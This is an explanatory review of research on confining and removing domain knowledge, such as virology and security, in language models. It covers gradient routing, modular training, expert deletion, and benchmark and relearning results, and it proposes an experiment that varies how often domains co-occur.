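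Wang and colleagues measured which subjects share experts. Using 20 million pages with WebOrganizer's topic labels, they averaged the router's probabilities within each page, then across all the pages on a topic. They compared topics using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same pattern of expert use and 0 for patterns with no expert in common. In the standard model, most pairs of topics had a similarity above 0.6. In EMO, most were below 0.4, and related topics used more similar experts than unrelated ones. The differences were clearer in later layers, which fits Whittington and colleagues' finding that mixing decreased towards the output of their small networks.

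Because WebOrganizer's topics are so broad, this analysis can't show whether biology and chemistry share experts.

Both models are public, so an analyst could repeat the comparison without training a new network, using separate yes-or-no labels for virology, biology, chemistry and security. For each pair of domains, the analyst would calculate lift from a sample of the training corpus. They would measure the similarity of expert use only on pages that contain one of the two domains but not the other, because mixed pages would make expert use look similar whatever the network had learned. If pairs with higher lift had more similar expert use in the standard model, that would be evidence about ordinary training. The comparison still couldn't separate the effects of co-occurrence and shared vocabulary, because related domains usually have both.

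### Reserving neurons for biology

A more forceful method is to choose before training which weights a domain can change. Cloud and colleagues introduced this method, called gradient routing, in 2024. A gradient lists how the loss on a batch of text would change with each weight, and training normally uses it to adjust all the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the text's subject, so that a page on viruses changes mainly the weights reserved for virology. After training, the developer can remove virology from the model by setting those weights to zero.

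*Beyond Data Filtering* tests a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. The network has 254 million weights, and biology articles make up 3.7% of its 3.7 billion training tokens. In every layer, the team reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology, along with one of the 32 heads, or parallel parts, of the attention mechanism. Training treats articles in three ways:

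- Biology articles pass through the whole network but change only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles pass through with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles pass through the whole network and can change any weight, as in ordinary training.

The team compared this method with two filters. The narrow filter deleted only biology articles, and the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The narrow filter made the model worse at these adjacent domains than an unfiltered model, even though it deleted none of their articles. It also made the model slightly better at history, culture and geography, because the model used the freed training time to train on other articles. Biology articles had therefore helped the model with medicine and chemistry more than with history.

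Articles in the adjacent domains also taught the model some biology, since the strict filter removed more knowledge of biology than the narrow one. In a relearning test, the team trained the filtered models further on biology. The narrowly filtered model needed about 85 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered model, and the strictly filtered one needed about 92 million. By this rough measure, the adjacent articles had taught as much biology as about 7 million tokens of biology text, compared with about 137 million tokens in the biology articles themselves. The difference between the two filtered models is small enough that it could be partly noise.

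With SGTM, the final loss on adjacent domains was between the losses with the two filters, and the loss on biology was higher than with either. The model learned some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, but it learned less biology from those articles than the narrowly filtered model did. Biology and its adjacent domains are clearly related on Wikipedia, but the team still confined much of the biology knowledge to fewer than 2% of the neurons.

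The adjacent domains still did worse than under the narrow filter. Some of this damage came from the method's general effect on learning, which also set back unrelated subjects by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. The rest may have occurred because the reserved weights stored some knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Each article had only one label, so an article on viral disease counted entirely as biology or as medicine.

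### How unlabeled text can reach the reserved weights

Cloud and colleagues proposed that much of the biology in medical articles goes to the reserved weights, even though SGTM lets most of these articles change any weight. They called this effect absorption. Labeled text first makes the reserved weights good at predicting the forget domain. Unlabeled text on the same domain then activates those weights strongly, so training adjusts them more than the others.

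*Beyond Data Filtering* looks for absorption in a network trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some weights reserved for Spanish. When the team ran Spanish text through the trained network without blocking any adjustments, the gradients were much larger, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than in the rest. But the other weights had gradients almost as large for Spanish as for English, so this measurement can't show that they stayed free of Spanish.

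A second test measured how much Spanish leaked into the other weights. The team removed the labels from 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, trained the network and then deleted the reserved weights. The network could still predict Spanish about as well as an ordinary network that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

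Leakage stayed at 2% or less in the largest network, with 64 million weights, even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Smaller networks leaked more.

English and Spanish are easy to separate because they have mostly different words and no story mixes them. Absorption could cause problems for a developer when one domain is nested in another, as virology is in biology. Labeled virology pages also contain general biology, so the weights reserved for virology would learn some of it. Unlabeled biology pages would then activate those weights and strengthen the biology knowledge in them, so deleting the weights would damage the model's knowledge of biology. The gradient and leakage tests cover only the two languages, so they don't measure how large this effect would be.

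### Modules for four domains

Roland and colleagues used gradient routing for four domains at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each domain. In their 800-million-weight network, each layer has 6,400 ordinary neurons, called the core, and 640 in each module. Text from a domain always changes that domain's module and changes the core half the time.

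| Domain | Source of the text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Papers in Europe PMC, an archive of life-science research | 40 million |
| Security | Preprints on security, networking and operating systems | 40 million |
| Nuclear physics | US Department of Energy research papers and physics preprints | 40 million |
| Lisp, a programming language | A public collection of code | 40 million |
| Core | Educational web pages, other code and general preprints | 16 billion |

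The team measured performance using a compute ratio, which converts a loss into an amount of training:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training an ordinary network needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{full training of the ordinary network}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the network matches an ordinary network trained on everything, and 0.5 means it matches that ordinary network halfway through training. Removing a module should lower the ratio for its domain and leave the ratios for other domains near 1.

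With its module switched on, virology had a ratio of about 0.98. Averaged over the domains, one GRAM network performed about as well as five separate networks trained on filtered data, both on the domains it kept and on those it removed. The paper plots most single-domain results without printing their values. Virology did equally well with only its own module switched on and with all four, so the domains also combined well.

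The team repeated the experiment with seven networks of 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. As the networks grew, the ratio for the removed domains fell, while performance on the core stayed close to that of an ordinary network. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small network improves on any domain mainly by learning general language, which it can get from other text, while a large one gains more from facts specific to the domain. This would make domains easier to separate in larger networks. But the ratio compares each network with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger networks were still better than the smaller ones at the removed domains in absolute terms.

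These results provide little evidence about correlated domains, because each document in the four domains came from a source chosen for a single subject and was labeled with only one domain. A module could also learn the style of its source. The team put general preprints in the core so that formatting wouldn't identify the security and physics papers, but this control is weaker for virology, whose papers came from a different archive. Web pages that mix virology with chemistry and company news would probably be harder to separate.

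General biology had no module or test of its own, so any damage to it from removing the virology module could be hidden in the average over all the core text. The team removed Lisp from the core code but doesn't describe removing virology from the web pages, so the core could have learned some virology too. The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep what it learns from virology papers apart from what it learns from security papers, but not that it can keep virology apart from general biology.

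A test on children's stories shows the drawbacks of separating topics into modules. The researchers reserved modules for 4 of 48 story topics and varied how often text on those topics could also change the model's core.

| How often topic text changes the core | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting topic text change the core improved both the core and the topics the team wanted to keep, but more of the removed topics also remained in the model. An earlier design called DEMix, which gives each topic its own neurons without a shared core, had compute ratios of only 0.25 on the core and 0.18 on the topics it kept. Each group of neurons had to learn basic language by itself, often from very little text. Sharing neurons across topics therefore seems to help with next-token prediction, at least when the topics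 have as much in common as children's stories do.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when half the training text had no labels. After Roland and colleagues removed all four modules from a network with 400 million weights, the average ratio for the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that could delete only the labeled half. Absorption would explain the difference, but they present it as a hypothesis. The unlabeled text still came from the same separate sources, so the task was easier than it would be with mixed web pages.

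### Moving a domain out of a finished model

Gradient routing requires training a network from the start. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, instead tries to move a domain into new experts after training. It works in four steps:

1. Copy the eight experts per layer that the forget domain uses most in excess of general text, and weaken the originals.
2. Train further, letting forget text change only the copies and general web text change only the originals, while teaching the router to send forget text to the copies.
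3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light cleanup called RMU, which pushes the network's activity on forget text towards a random direction.

The second step raised the copies' share of the router's weight on biosecurity text to between 65% and 76%. Deleting the copies from Intern-S2 lowered its score on WMDP-Bio, the test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, from 79.4% to 64.3%. As a check, the team separately deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts, and the score barely changed.

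But even after training designed to collect the forget domain in a few experts, much of it remained outside them. The unmodified Intern-S2 had scored 83.4%, and guessing gives 25%, so about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing survived the deletion. Jin and colleagues attribute this to knowledge left in the original experts and in weights that the second step doesn't train, such as those for attention. The cleanup then lowered the score to 29.6%.

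Deletion and cleanup together damaged adjacent domains far more than others. The next table compares each model before and after both steps, using MMLU questions. The adjacent subjects are the ten on biology and health when the forget domain is biosecurity, and the four on computer science when it is security.

| Model | Forget domain | Adjacent subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biosecurity | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
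| Intern-S2 | Biosecurity | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | Biosecurity | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Security | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% |
| Intern-S2 | Security | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% |
| Gemma 4 | Security | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% |

For Intern-S2 and biosecurity, the paper also reports a smaller drop in adjacent subjects, from 85.8% to 68.2%. The 85.8% is the score of a version that had the cleanup but no deletion, not of the untouched model, so the drop measures only the added effect of moving and deleting the experts.

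The cleanup alone mostly hid the knowledge. It lowered WMDP-Bio to 33.3%, but the score returned to 81.0% after further training on ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. The full REX model, trained on the same instructions, reached only 55.0%. So although the cleanup lowered scores in adjacent subjects by only about 3 points, that small loss doesn't show that the domains were separate inside the network. An analyst who measures collateral damage should also check that the forget-domain knowledge is gone.

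The damage doesn't show that biosecurity and general biology shared the deleted experts, either. Intern-S2's overall MMLU score fell from 85.0% to 83.2% during the second step, to 82.3% after the deletion, and to 81.0% after the cleanup. Deleting the experts caused only about a quarter of the total loss, and changes to the remaining weights caused the rest. A text on viruses probably also explains some general biology, and REX treats the whole text as forget text, so even a network with separate units for the two domains could lose biology this way. Part of the loss is intended, because MMLU's health subjects include virology, but virology is only one of those ten subjects.

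The security rows give a rough test of unrelated domains. In Intern-S2, removing security lowered the other subjects by 0.6 points on average. Biology and health make up about 15% of all MMLU questions, so if they had accounted for the entire loss and no other subject had changed, they would have fallen by about 4 points, compared with 15 for computer science. The same calculation gives at most about 7 points for Qwen3.5 and 12 for Gemma 4. Biology therefore seems to have much less in common with security than computer science does, as we'd expect of domains that rarely appear on the same page.

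One result from Gemma 4 does not fit this pattern. Deleting its security experts lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 63.1% to 53.6%, a drop as large as the one in its security score. Mathematics may share some reasoning with computing, or both may use the same experts by accident, as superposition allows. Accidental overlap is more likely, because the same deletion lowered the other two models' mathematics scores by only about 1 point or less.

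### An experiment that varies only co-occurrence

None of these studies changed how often two domains appear together while keeping everything else the same. In ordinary text, domains that share many pages also share vocabulary, and some domains are much rarer than others, so co-occurrence, vocabulary or rarity could explain why two domains use the same units. Dorrell and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues separated the causes on a small scale by editing the training data, the former for small networks and the latter for the months in word embeddings. An experimenter could do the same with domains in a language model.

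The experimenter would collect passages that each cover only one domain and combine them into documents, for example four passages to a document. Every version of the corpus would contain the same passages and differ only in how they are grouped into documents, so the frequency of each domain, the vocabulary and the total length would stay the same. The table shows five versions of a corpus of 100,000 documents, in which 2,000 contain virology and 2,000 contain security.

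| Version | Both | Virology only | Security only | Lift | Range independence | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | Separate | Little cost to overlap |
| Independent | 40 | 1,960 | 1,960 | 1 | Separate | No consistent overlap |
| Correlated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 | Separate | Similar directions |
| Nearly inseparable | 1,990 | 10 | 10 | 49.75 | Separate | Very similar directions |
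| Inseparable | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Shared | Very similar directions |

The last two rows provide the sharpest test. They differ in only 20 documents and have almost the same lift, so superposition predicts almost the same network. Under strict range independence, those 20 documents determine whether the domains have separate units. A real network can tolerate errors on rare pages, so the experimenter should also try versions with 100 and 500 documents in each "only" pile to see how many are needed to change the result.

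Repeating the experiment with virology and chemistry would show the effect of related content. If the two shared units even when they never appeared in the same document, the likely cause would be vocabulary or similar reasoning. Co-occurrence would be the likely cause if virology and security shared units only in the correlated versions. Testing nested domains requires a separate version in which one domain is rarer, for example with 1,000 virology documents that all contain biology.

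The networks should be ordinary ones, with no reserved weights and no rule about pools. Attention should work within documents but not across them, or accidental neighbors would blur the differences between versions. Each network would then face the same test passages, each containing one domain. The experimenter would use half of them to find the 1% of neurons whose removal does most harm to virology, switch those neurons off, and measure the loss on the other half:

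$$\text{spillover} = \frac{\text{rise in loss on security}}{\text{rise in loss on virology}}$$

A spillover near 0 means the neurons serve virology but not security, and a spillover near 1 means they serve both about equally. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much harm any deletion of that size does. The experimenter should run the test in both directions, because the neurons that matter most to security might also serve virology even if those that matter most to virology don't serve security.

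The experiment has five versions for each of two pairs of domains, and three training runs of each version, so it needs 30 networks. If each is the size of the Wikipedia network in *Beyond Data Filtering*, training all 30 takes about 110 billion tokens, roughly a ninth of what Wang and colleagues used for one model.

The main weakness is that the documents would be artificial. When a real page moves from virology to chemistry, the first passage helps predict the second. Passages joined at random would give little such help, so a network might ignore the pairing. A second experiment could use real mixed and single-domain pages, repeating some and dropping others until the domain frequencies match. This would be more realistic, but the text would differ between versions.

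The joined documents also keep the two domains in separate passages. If the network developed separate units even in the inseparable version, either range independence would be wrong or it should be applied to passages rather than documents. Alternating sentences from the two domains within each joined document would help show which explanation is right.
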